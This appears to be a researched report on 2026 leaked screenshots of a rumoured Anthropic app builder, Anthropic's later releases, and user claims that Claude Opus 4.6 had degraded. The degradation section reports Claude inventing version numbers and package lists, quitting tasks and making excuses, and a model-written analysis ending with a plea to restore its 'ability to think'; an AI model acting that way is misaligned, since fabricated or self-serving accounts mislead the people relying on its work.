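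The name "Claude Builder" does not seem to appear in the images. RAXXO Studios described nearly every element of the first one, including an error message in the corner, but mentioned no product name. PiunikaWeb and Sherry, who describe the later images, don't mention one either. *Leaked screenshots reveal Anthropic's secret full-stack app builder* (Gülen, 2026) includes a post by another X user who says the feature is "called" "Let's ship something great", apparently mistaking the on-screen headline for the name. This mistake would have been unlikely if the screen had shown a name, so "Claude Builder" is most likely a commentator's label. Anthropic is not known to have used it. The company released a product named Claude Ship in November, but *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing pull requests.

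### No connection with the leaked code

It is a mistake to credit the app builder to the source leak, because no known reading of the leaked code describes it. None of the flags that readers found in the code is clearly connected to it, and summaries such as *Inside Claude Code* list Kairos, voice input and Ultraplan but no app builder.

There was little reason to expect the leaked code to mention the app builder, because the leak exposed Claude Code, while the screenshots show the Claude chatbot, whose web application did not leak. Anthropic could have finished the app builder by March without leaving any trace in the leaked files, so its absence from them is not evidence that the screenshots were fake.

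Geeky Gadgets correctly credited "leaked screenshots", but its article grouped them with other "recent leaks" and with the claim that Opus 4.6 had become worse. Someone skimming it could easily have assumed that everything came from one source. The X post that mistook the headline for a name also began "Anthropic just leaked screenshots", which presented the company as the leaker. Gülen's article treated the screenshots and the source leak as separate events and described the app builder as distinct from Claude Code, though it misdated the source leak to March 2023.

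A second interface probably added to the confusion, because anyone who saw both in the same thread could have assumed they had the same origin. PiunikaWeb reported that @hysteresis_x had also spotted a new desktop view for Claude Code, in which a user could work on several repositories (separate code projects) in one session. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests Claude Code upgrade to rival Codex Superapp* (2026) gave its codename as "Epitaxy" and reported that it had first surfaced "alongside" the source leak, which could mean in the leaked code or only at about the same time. vibecodehq wrote that Epitaxy had surfaced in the code itself, and found that Anthropic's redesigned desktop app of mid-April closely matched it.

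Epitaxy was plainly for programmers, while the app builder's users might never have seen a repository. *Leaked Screenshots Reveal Claude's New Desktop App*, from VibecodedThis, describes a main page with open sessions and pull requests, and a row of tabs with a different repository in each. Other panels would show Claude's plan, its subagents' tasks and the changes to the code. A developer whose shop had its website in one repository and its phone app in another could ask Claude to add gift cards to both, without running two sessions and passing information between them.

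### What the screens showed

The first image showed a start page. The headline "Let's ship something great" appeared below the Claude logo and a pixel-art mascot. The text box contained the sample request "Build a minimal hello world landing page with a red button." Four buttons offered templates for an AI chatbot, a photo album, the arcade game Space Invaders and a landing page. A section headed "Your Projects" was further down.

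A menu on the same page showed Opus 4.6. RAXXO Studios concluded that the builder "runs on Opus 4.6", but the menu let users switch models, so the image shows only which one this user had selected.

The later images showed the inside of a project. AI For Business' *Claude Is Coming After Lovable And Other Vibe-Coding Tools*, a newsletter from April 13, gives the longest list of what was there:

- **Recipes menu:** ready-made requests to connect a database, add sign-in, look for security risks, switch on dark mode, try out different designs and check the preview with a screenshot.
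- **Project dashboard:** Security, Website, Database, Storage, Authentication, Users, Secrets, and Logs.
- **Main window:** a live preview of the app and a button to publish it.

Sherry also mentions an analytics dashboard. While the builder prepared a preview, the user could play a pixel-art game, which Sherry compares to the dinosaur game in Chrome.

It is less clear whether any image showed an app that the builder had made. AI For Business describes a working retro-style game that came from a single prompt. This may have been the Space Invaders template or the game for passing the time. If it was the second, the newsletter mistook part of the interface for a finished app.

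RAXXO Studios had seen no sign of a database or sign-in on the start page, and wondered whether Anthropic would host the apps or only provide their code. The later images settled the question about the database and sign-in. The publish button suggests that Anthropic would host the apps too, but none of the descriptions mentions a published app's web address, a custom domain or a price.

### From a prompt to a published site

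The images showed labels and buttons but not the processes behind them. Any description of how the parts would have worked together is inferred from their names and from how Lovable and Claude Code handle similar jobs.

Suppose the secretary of a hiking club, who doesn't program, wants a website where members can share photos. The secretary picks the photo album template and types "Make an album for our hiking club, with one page for each walk."

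Anthropic's servers would first have to start a session with a virtual computer on which Claude could write files and run programs. The start page's error message, "Session couldn't be created", probably came from this step. Claude would then write the app's code, install the components it needs and start it while the secretary plays the game.

The album now appears in the live preview, which only the secretary can see at this stage. "Screenshot and verify preview" would presumably make Claude look at the page as a visitor would. Claude Code's desktop app works this way. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes Claude starting an app, looking at it and reading its error messages, and Anthropic's documentation adds that Claude also clicks buttons and fills in forms. In the album, Claude might notice that the page crops tall photos and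 cuts off the hikers' heads, which could happen even if the code runs without an error.

So far the album can't save anything permanently. "Connect a database" would let it store the date of each walk and the captions. Photos are large files, so apps usually put them in separate file storage and record only their locations in the database. That would explain why the dashboard had both a Database and a Storage section. Lovable also provides databases and file storage separately.

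The club wants only members to see the photos, so the secretary chooses "Set up sign-in". The Authentication section would control how people sign in, for example with a password or a Google account. The Users section would list everyone who had joined and let the secretary remove anyone who had left the club. Claude also has to write rules about what each member may do. Mistakes in these rules are easy to miss in a preview, because the secretary owns the site and is allowed to do everything.

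The security scan would look for mistakes such as hiding the album's Delete button from ordinary members while the server still accepts their delete requests. A member with a little technical knowledge could then erase the whole album. To catch this, the scan would have to examine the server's rules as well as the page.

The Secrets section would matter once the album used an outside service, such as one that emails members about new photos. The email company would give the club a key, which works like a password for programs. If Claude wrote the key into the page's code, anyone could find it and send email at the club's expense. An app builder therefore keeps the key on the server, and the app uses it only there.

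Dark mode would be the simplest recipe, since it mostly changes colors. "Explore design directions" probably produced several looks for the user to compare.

When the secretary published the album, the builder would have to copy it to a public server, give it a web address and encrypt the traffic. Logs would then record what happened on the site. If members complained that uploads were failing, the logs might show that the photos were too large, and Claude could raise the limit or shrink the files. The secretary could reopen the album for such repairs through "Your Projects".

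Publishing would also create a long-term obligation for Anthropic. Unlike a chatbot's answer, a club's website has to stay online, with backups and security fixes, for as long as the club relies on it. Anthropic would have to decide what happened to the photos if the secretary stopped paying for Claude. None of the descriptions of the images covers this.

### How the builder differed from artifacts

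Claude could already make small apps as artifacts, which are documents, pages or programs that appear beside the conversation. In mid-2025 Anthropic let these apps call Claude while running, so users could build a language tutor or a game whose characters remembered what the player had said. The table compares Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025) with the screenshots.

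| Need | AI-powered artifacts at launch in 2025 | App-builder screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data after a visitor leaves | No persistent storage | Database and Storage sections |
| Let people sign in | Visitors use their Claude accounts | A sign-in recipe, with Authentication and Users sections |
| Use outside services | Not yet possible | Probably possible, judging by the Secrets section |
| Put the app online | The creator shares a link | The creator presses a publish button |
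| Pay for the app's use of Claude | Each visitor's own subscription | Not shown |

Artifacts suited apps that could start fresh each time, such as a quiz or a tool for exploring a spreadsheet. The hiking club's album would not have worked as an artifact in 2025, because the captions would have disappeared by the next visit.

RAXXO Studios called the app builder "the next logical step" after artifacts. It would have removed the main limits of artifacts, but it would also have complicated payment. Using an AI-powered artifact counted against the user's own Claude plan, so the creator paid nothing even if thousands of people used it. Visitors to a public website with its own sign-in may not have Claude accounts. If the secretary had used the chatbot template instead of building an album, either the secretary or Anthropic would have had to pay for every conversation.

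### How far to trust the images

PiunikaWeb thought the screenshots were too detailed to dismiss easily as early concept ideas. The start page, recipes and dashboard all fit the same kind of product, and they include routine features, such as logs, that someone making a quick fake might have left out.

But by April 2026, the tools that Claude Builder supposedly threatened could produce a convincing copy of such an interface from a short description. A forger could also have taken the dashboard's features from Lovable, which publicly advertised a database, sign-in, file storage, security scanning and secrets management. AI For Business found the interface "almost identical to Lovable", as one would expect of either a genuine competitor or a fake modelled on Lovable.

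RAXXO Studios argued that the error message pointed to "real infrastructure behind the UI", meaning working servers, but the message does not establish this. The interface may have requested a session from a server that rejected the request, or there may have been no server to contact. Either could happen if someone outside Anthropic had switched on a hidden page before the company was ready to support it. The page would then be genuine, but the image would not show that the builder worked. None of the reports explains how @hysteresis_x obtained the images.

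The large number of views does not corroborate the pictures, because millions of people were looking at the same few images. @marmaduke091 is described only as resharing them, and no known account shows the app builder running for a second, independent person. Epitaxy had better support, because its screenshots came from TestingCatalog and two of the repositories in them had names beginning with "tc", which suggests that TestingCatalog's staff had opened the interface with their own projects.

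Enterprise DNA wrote that The Information, a technology news site, had broken the story of the app builder on April 14, "backed by leaked screenshots". The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 and AI design tool* summarizes the same report as covering a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a tool for designing websites and presentations, both of which could come out that week. The summary does not mention a database, sign-in or an app builder.

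The Information was probably describing another product. Its report compared the design tool with Adobe, Figma and Wix, while the screenshots reminded people of Lovable and Bolt. Presentations were central to the design tool but do not appear in any description of the screenshots. The two products overlap on landing pages, which may be why they were conflated. Enterprise DNA cites Gülen's outlet, Dataconomy, as its source, but Gülen's article doesn't mention The Information. Enterprise DNA also cites a prediction market that put the chance of "an imminent launch" above 95%, but doesn't say what would launch.

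AI For Business reported that Anthropic had published the "exact technical architecture" behind the feature on March 24, but did not name the document. Even a detailed engineering article about how Claude builds apps would show only that Anthropic was working on the technique, not that it was building this feature. Anthropic could have meant the technique for Claude Code or for its customers.

Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the app builder. Sherry received no immediate reply to a request for comment, and PiunikaWeb found no acknowledgment of the screenshots. The silence is very weak evidence either way, since companies often refuse to discuss unreleased products. Anthropic had confirmed the source leak within a day, but that code was already public and had come from its own package.

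The images are more likely genuine than not. They agree with one another, they fit the direction of Anthropic's earlier work on artifacts, and the person who posted them was right about the desktop view, although TestingCatalog was reporting on that too. This evidence is still much weaker than the evidence for the features in the leaked code, and it supports only the claim that Anthropic was trying out such an interface. AI For Business expected a release in "weeks, not months", but none of the described images contained a date.

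### Competing with customers

The screenshots caused alarm because Anthropic supplied the companies it seemed about to compete with. Anthropic's marketplace page *App building platform* advertises Lovable as powered by Claude and connected to the Claude app. *Software development platform* advertises Replit in a similar way, and *AI-native development platform* does the same for Bolt.

Lovable had a large business to lose. Gülen reports that it had reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue by November 2025 and raised $330 million at a $6.6 billion valuation that December. In a later case study, Anthropic put that revenue at $400 million and reported more than 200,000 new projects a day. On a web page comparing itself with Claude, Lovable argues that Claude "provides no backend", the part of an app that runs on a server, and that Lovable supplies the database, sign-in, file storage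 and hosting. The dashboard in the screenshots had a section for most of these.

Ben Vinegar, a commenter on X quoted by PiunikaWeb, compared Anthropic to Amazon, which sells other companies' goods alongside its own Amazon Basics versions. In this view, Anthropic can see how much each customer uses Claude and copy whatever is doing well. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had done this with app builders, and it would not have needed to, because Lovable's growth was in the news. Private data would be more useful later, for example in learning which requests most often go wrong, and RAXXO Studios suggested that Claude's own conversations already gave Anthropic plenty of such data.

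The argument about costs is stronger. Each time a customer asks for a change, Lovable pays its model supplier a price that includes the supplier's profit, while Anthropic would pay only for the computing. Anthropic could also include the builder in existing Claude plans. AI For Business gives Lovable's starting price as about $25 a month, so a Claude subscriber who also uses Lovable pays about $300 a year more. Lovable would have to persuade that person that its version was still worth the money. However, no one outside Anthropic knew what the builder would cost or how quickly building an app would use up a subscriber's allowance.

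Other commenters worried that if Anthropic had its own app builder, it might give competitors worse terms or an older model, which one of them called "scary to think about". Anthropic had a reason not to, because it earns money from every app that Lovable's customers build with Claude. But it did not depend on that money. The Decoder reported in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion. Lovable's entire revenue of $400 million would be a little over 1% of that, and Lovable spends only part of it on Claude.

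Eric Simons, the chief executive of Bolt, was the only head of a major app-building company known to have replied in the first few days. Simons wrote on X that Bolt had been preparing for this since its launch in October 2024. Simons said the market was still a "growing pie", but that the "easy wins are officially over" and companies that had raised money at very high valuations might regret it. Simons expected the survivors to be those that served particular kinds of work deeply and kept their customers. Bolt also used models from several suppliers, open-source models and models of its own. Although a chief executive has every reason to sound calm in public, Simons conceded much of the critics' case, accepting that selling simple app-making to the general public would become a harder business.

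Sherry found no public response from Anton Osika of Lovable or Amjad Masad of Replit. Gülen reports that Elena Verna, Lovable's head of growth, considered large AI companies a greater threat than smaller rivals, but does not present this as a reply to the screenshots. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader saw a broader strategy that could take Anthropic into software for law, sales, marketing and finance.

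The dispute soon grew beyond app builders. In June 2026, The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* summarized reporting by The Information that Anthropic had asked the design companies Figma and Canva to partner on its design tool, Claude Design, and then, just before the release, added features that made the tool a direct competitor. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

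The worry about access also had some basis. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and quietly reduced its performance for customers who used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, the company agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. It said the limits were meant to keep rival laboratories and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own technology. That reason would not apply to a simple app such as a hiking club's photo album, but developers told The Information they feared that similar limits could spread to ordinary features of AI-powered apps.

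The Decoder compared Anthropic's position with those of Microsoft and Google, which favored their own products on platforms they controlled and which courts later found to be illegal monopolies. App builders had more options than the companies that depended on those platforms, because they could buy models from Anthropic's competitors, as Bolt already did. Switching would protect them if they lost access to Claude, but not against competition from a cheaper app builder inside Claude. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative supplier, also competed with many of its own customers.

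## What Anthropic released after the app-builder screenshots

By early December 2026, Anthropic had not released an app builder like the one in the April screenshots. Several of the parts shown existed in some form, but in different products. A Claude user who wanted a website with its own database, sign-in and hosting still needed another company's service.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps from October 21 to November 30 list installable artifacts, a meeting assistant and a personal finance page, but no app builder like the one in the screenshots. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)*, published on October 20, names six app builders, including Lovable, Bolt and Replit Agent. It classes Claude Code as a coding tool, meaning one that works on code in users' own repositories.

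### Claude Design and the desktop app

Anthropic released Claude Design in April, soon after the screenshots. A user describes a landing page, mock-up or clickable prototype, and Claude draws a first version. The user can then comment on any element, edit the text, or change spacing and color with sliders.

In June, Anthropic linked Claude Design with Claude Code. The /design-sync command imports a company's design system (the colors, fonts and components its products share), and /design lets a developer start a design without leaving Claude Code. A developer could mock up a shop's checkout page and have Claude Code write the working version, but would still need somewhere to run it. For that step, Anthropic's *Claude Design* page points to partners, quoting executives from Wix, which offers a backend for finished designs, and Vercel, which puts them online.

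The redesigned desktop app of mid-April closely matched Epitaxy, the other interface that @hysteresis_x had posted. Claude Code still supported sessions with several repositories in November, when Anthropic changed their storage on customers' own machines to give each repository in a session its own folder. Anthropic added a browser to the desktop app in July, which may correspond to the leaked WEB_BROWSER_TOOL flag. Both features help people who already have code, but neither puts a finished app online.

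### Artifacts that store data

Artifacts, which Anthropic added to Claude Code on June 18, were closer to the app builder in the screenshots. They let Claude Code publish a web page at a private address and update it during a session. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* suggests using them for dashboards and release checklists.

TIC's en la Web's *Claude Code Artifacts no es tu demo en vivo* (2026) objected that Anthropic was marketing a static capture as a live page, and argued that one sentence from the documentation belonged in the announcement's headline. Anthropic wrote there that an artifact was "a capture of work, not an application" and could not store what a visitor typed into a form.

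Anthropic later removed the phrase "not an application" and the statement about forms. The newer documentation still describes an artifact as one page with no backend, and Anthropic tells anyone who needs a hosted tool with a backend to run it on their own infrastructure.

The bigger change came in the main Claude app on September 16, when Anthropic merged its chatbot with Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and added shared documents and presentations, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*. Artifacts made in a chat before that date are now "legacy" artifacts, which can store up to 20 MB of text, and only after the user publishes them. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, a new artifact can by default store 100 MB of data in up to 25,000 records. It can also hold up to 5,000 uploaded files totaling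 up to 1 GB. The creator decides which data is private to each user and which everyone shares. Storage requires a paid plan.

A Claude Code changelog entry from November 6 calls this an "artifact database" and mentions rows that other people may have written. An artifact can have a database but no backend, presumably because Anthropic runs the storage and the page only sends requests to it. The user cannot add server code, so there is no safe place to put custom rules for who may delete a record.

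Most of Anthropic's other additions to artifacts were for office work. On October 8, it took documents, slides and designs out of beta and introduced dashboards that query a company's existing database. Users had already made more than 45 million documents, slides and designs by then (*Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude*, 2026). Anthropic added spreadsheets and whiteboards on November 10 (*Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors*, 2026).

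### The hiking club's album as an artifact

The hiking club's photo album would not have worked as an artifact in 2025, but it would partly work now. Claude could give each walk its own tab on a single page and keep the dates and captions in shared storage. If a typical photo is 5 MB, the album has room for about 200 photos, or four per member for a club of 50.

Giving the members access is harder. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, a beta feature lets a user invite up to 50 outside people to an artifact by email, but each of them needs a Claude account. Members who want to add photos need editing access, which also lets them change the page and invite others. The builder in the screenshots had separate sections for sign-in and users, so the secretary could probably have let members upload photos without letting them redesign the site.

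The secretary could instead share a public link, which opens most artifacts without an account. But visitors must sign in to Claude to read the stored data, and they can't change it. Someone without an account might see the album's title and empty tabs.

The chatbot template in the screenshots has an even weaker equivalent. Under current sharing rules, the parts of a new artifact that use Claude do not work for outside visitors, though they did in legacy artifacts. Anthropic's general help page on artifacts still describes the older arrangement without distinguishing new artifacts from legacy ones, so some creators may discover the limit only after sharing a link.

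### Installing an artifact as an app

On November 24, Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) introduced "Install as app" in beta. An installed artifact has its own icon and window and updates when someone edits the original. Anthropic's staff had used the feature to make an image editor, a file manager and a small computer performance monitor.

The user chooses one of three levels of permission for each app:

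- **Default:** the app can do only what it could do in a browser.
- **App permissions:** it can ask to use features that Claude controls closely, such as notifications and keyboard shortcuts.
- **Full computer access:** it can ask to run programs and to read, change or delete files without asking each time.

Permission covers only the current version of an app, so Claude asks again after every update, even if the user made the change. However, if part of the app comes from another website, that part can change without Claude asking again.

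In *A Closer Look at Claude’s Mac “Apps”*, Viticci (2026) tested the feature by asking for a tool that shows what is filling up a Mac's disk. Claude had a working version after a few minutes, but it needed further changes to be good. The app was a single HTML file, the format of an ordinary web page. Its Dock icon opened a small launcher that used the main Claude app's software to display the page. Installed apps therefore need the Claude app to be running and signed in. Foroudian adds in *Claude install artifacts as apps* that the user must be online.

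In *Claude’s “Mac App” Artifacts*, Tsai (2026) objected to how these apps get access to files. macOS normally asks the user about each app separately, but here the user gives access to Claude, which can then pass it on to any of the small apps. Although Claude asks about each one, the user has to rely on Claude's checks instead of the operating system's. Tsai also raised the possibility that a bug could let another program pose as an installed artifact, but reported no case of this.

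Viticci saw the feature as a first step toward disrupting Apple's App Store, which may be right, but it doesn't match the screenshots well. The publish button in the screenshots would apparently have put an app on the web for anyone to visit, while "Install as app" puts one on the computer of someone who already uses Claude. "Install as app" would suit the secretary's own list of unpaid membership fees better than the club's album.

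### Why Claude Ship is a different tool

Anthropic released Claude Ship in beta on November 23. The word "ship" also appears in the screenshots' headline, "Let's ship something great", but this is weak evidence of a connection because programmers have long used the word to mean releasing software.

The pictured builder started with a request from somebody who might have no code at all. Claude Ship starts with a pull request, so the team must already have a software project. Suppose a developer at an online shop proposes a change to its gift cards:

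1. Code Review, which was already generally available, looks for bugs in the change and tries to disprove its own findings before it posts them.
2. An agent called PR Steward fixes failed tests and conflicts with other people's changes. It comments on what it changed and how to undo it.
3. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the team has written. The policy might let Claude approve a corrected spelling but require a person to approve anything that affects payments.

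Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged between June and September, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed about 20% more changes. Claude's review was only one part of the team's process, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the tool. The announcement does not describe creating a new app, giving it a database or hosting it.

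### The pictured parts and their nearest equivalents

The table lists the closest feature Anthropic has released to each part of the screenshots. Some are older than the screenshots. In 2025, for example, The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude can now build AI apps* described sharing small apps by link.

| Pictured part | Nearest feature from Anthropic | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates for apps | Design template, which covers landing pages and prototypes | Out of beta October 8, 2026 | Anthropic |
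| Live preview | Claude Code artifacts that update during a session | June 18, 2026 | TIC's en la Web |
| Database | Stored data in artifacts | By November 6, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Sign-in | Visitors' Claude accounts, with email invitations in beta | Invitations by late 2026 | Anthropic |
| Secrets | Network secrets for cloud sessions, not for published apps | By October 31, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Logs of a published app | None found | – | – |
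| Security scan | Code Review, for pull requests only | By November 23, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Publishing | A public link to an artifact | 2025 | The Decoder |

Artifacts need a secrets section less than ordinary websites do. An artifact uses outside services such as Slack through the viewer's own connection, and the page never receives the password or key. This is safer than giving keys to a beginner, but every viewer needs an account with both Claude and the other service. A public website would normally use its owner's key for everyone.

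Partners' products came much closer to matching all the features in the screenshots. The *Macaly Cloud* page in Anthropic's marketplace describes a connector that lets Claude create an app in the partner's workspace, with a database, sign-in and payments. Claude can read the logs when a check fails, produce a live preview and publish the app when the user explicitly asks. The app can have its own web address. Another partner, Base44, lets companies pay for a full-stack builder with their existing Anthropic credits. On its *Netlify Enterprise* page, Anthropic recommends Netlify for putting apps built with Claude online. A user could therefore get most of what the screenshots showed without leaving Claude, though another company would run the app.

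### What probably became of the builder

Anthropic may have released the builder in pieces. The strongest evidence is that artifacts gained file uploads, more storage and their own desktop windows within a few months. Anthropic also removed the phrase "not an application" from the documentation, which is consistent with this. But it had been adding to artifacts since long before April, and it would have had good reasons to let them store data even without the builder. The most recognizable parts of the screenshots, the menu of recipes and the project dashboard, have not appeared in any known release.

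Anthropic may also have postponed the builder. The wait of nearly eight months since the screenshots was weak evidence of cancellation, because Claude Duet, the closest counterpart to the proactive part of Kairos, came almost seven months after the source leak. The long-term work of running other people's websites could easily delay a product even if its interface was ready.

If Anthropic dropped the builder, it may have wanted to avoid competing with its own customers. Lovable was still adopting Anthropic's new models, and its *Blog* announced the addition of Opus 5.5 on September 22. However, partnerships had not stopped Anthropic from competing with Figma in design. Anthropic's advice to host backends elsewhere is also weak evidence of its plans, because it would have to give that advice while the builder was unreleased.

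It is also possible that Anthropic never planned a single product. Staff often build a working interface to try out an idea, and some of what they learned could have gone into artifacts while the rest went unused. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, since it accounts for both the detailed screenshots and the lack of a matching release. But it is hard to test, because outsiders can't tell an abandoned experiment from a delayed product.

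## Claims that Claude Opus 4.6 had been changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its flagship model, in February 2026. By April, many users believed it had gotten worse. They complained on X, GitHub and Reddit that Claude gave up on tasks halfway, contradicted itself and made things up. VentureBeat (2026) reported that some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning they were paying the same price for a weaker product.

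Geeky Gadgets repeated the claim in the April 14 article that also covered the app builder. It described lower accuracy and weaker reasoning, and said Anthropic might have silently updated the model or moved resources to the then-unreleased Opus 4.7. The article relied on developers' complaints and cited no leaked code. It also wrongly said that Anthropic had not addressed the issue. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had answered a long complaint on GitHub on April 6.

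### How a model can seem worse

Suppose a developer asks Claude to change how an online shop calculates tax. Claude edits one file but misses two others that use the same calculation, though it would have found all three a month earlier.

Anthropic might have changed the model's weights. The developer would then see the problem in every program that uses Opus 4.6, including those that call it directly through Anthropic's API (the interface for other companies' software), and no setting would fix it. Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number (Willison, 2025). A fault on Anthropic's servers could look much the same to users. In August 2025, a bad update to the software that runs the models made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours.

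Anthropic might instead have changed the default level of Claude Code's "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At lower effort, Claude may stop looking after the first file. Everyone who kept the default would notice a change at about the same time, and the developer could undo it by choosing a higher level.

The third possibility is a fault in Claude Code itself. Claude might have found all three files and then lost its notes about two of them. Such a fault can be intermittent, so the developer might have trouble in a long session but not in a new one, while a colleague sees nothing wrong.

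It is also possible that nothing changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions that people get used to a model that once amazed them and start to notice its mistakes.

### The session logs

The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who filed a complaint on GitHub on April 2. She and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running many Claude Code agents at once on software for compilers and graphics chips. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 of their session transcripts from January 30 to April 1, which contain 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command).

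| Measure | Jan. 30–Feb. 12 | Feb. 13–Mar. 7 | Mar. 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimated that the median length of Claude's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February, a drop of 67%. An X post on April 7 apparently used the same figure as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. But a 67% drop in reasoning length doesn't necessarily mean a 67% drop in quality, and many tasks need little reasoning.

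The fall in file reading is hard to dismiss, because anyone can count reads and edits without judging their quality, but the comparison has weaknesses. All the data came from one team's projects. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last, so a few unusual jobs could have raised the early average. The team also expanded its work, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Agents on new projects may behave differently even if the model is the same.

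Some of the most widely repeated numbers are even less reliable. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early went off 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to this behavior, so it may not have existed earlier. The report also says that monthly requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold while the number of prompts stayed about the same. But it counts 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests in February. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February request count is almost certainly incomplete and the 80-fold figure is unreliable.

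The logs give almost no support to the idea that Claude reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy, as it might if the company were short of computing power. The report's evidence was that, after early March, the hour of the day with the most reasoning had 8.8 times as much as the hour with the least, up from 2.6 times. But the top hour, 1 a.m. Pacific time, had only 13 samples. Without that hour and another with 50 samples, the ratio falls back to 2.6.

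Opus 4.6 wrote the report and ended it with a plea to get its "ability to think" back. Some readers distrusted the report for that reason. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's running account of the dispute, correctly replies that counts of reads and edits are mechanical. The model's explanations of those counts deserve more caution.

### Anthropic's first answers

Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. Laurenzo had blamed an early March change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, but Cherny said this affected only the display. He pointed to two other changes. Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides at each turn how much to reason, since February 9, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium in early March. Users could raise it again with a command.

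Adaptive thinking is the only change Cherny named that came early enough to explain the drop in February. Claude's reasoning was still fully visible in the logs then, which rules out the display change, and Anthropic didn't lower the effort setting until March.

According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had solved the problem. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". However, Laurenzo did not conclude that Anthropic had replaced the model, and wrote that the "raw model" could still do the work it had done before.

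Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, then reported a more specific problem in five transcripts from a user whose sessions had been at high effort throughout. Claude had invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had not reasoned at all, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another tried it and soon got similarly poor results.

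### A benchmark with two different tests

On April 12, the company BridgeMind posted on X that Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. BridgeMind runs BridgeBench, which includes a test of how often models make things up. Opus 4.6 had scored 83.3% on that test a week earlier and ranked second, but in the retest it scored 68.3% and ranked tenth.

The two runs used different tests. In *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, Okoth (2026) reports that Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, objected to the comparison because the first run had only 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer.

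If all 30 tasks counted equally, these figures imply that Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. It did much worse on the new tasks than on the old ones on the same day, so the new tasks were probably harder. The estimate is rough because the first run's published score of 83.3% doesn't match the 87.6% Calcraft gives for the same six tasks, so the two figures may be based on slightly different measures.

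A small test can suggest a decline even when the tasks are equally hard. Imagine a model that always has a 70% chance of passing any task:

1. On a test of 6 tasks, it has a 42% chance of passing at least 5, for a score of 83% or more.
2. On a test of 30 tasks, it has only about an 8% chance of scoring that high. It will usually pass about 21, for a score of 70%.
3. Someone who runs the small test first and the large one a week later could easily see a fall from 83% to 70%, though the model has not changed.

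BridgeMind could have reduced this problem by running the same tasks several times on each date. A commenter in bratao's discussion thread *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026) assumed that BridgeMind had run the test only once, because its website didn't list the number of runs.

A better-designed test found no drop in performance. The group Marginlab ran Claude Code daily on selected tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a programming benchmark, to look for statistically significant declines, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that Marginlab's tracker still showed normal performance in early April, when Laurenzo's complaint was spreading.

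This result is stronger evidence against a collapse than against a modest decline. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and Claude usually passes 27, chance will often move the result by three or four tasks. A real drop of three percentage points would lower it by only one or two. Benchmark tasks also tend to start in a fresh session, while many complaints were about long ones. *The Claude Code Nerf* adds that Claude often recovers from its mistakes, so it can pass a test even when the way it got there would have frustrated someone watching.

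Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, but the published account does not describe how the team combined these measures, so the figure is hard to assess.

### The postmortem of April 23

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code that also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

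| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4–April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Restored the high default |
| Bug that discarded Claude's reasoning | March 26–April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Repaired in version 2.1.101 |
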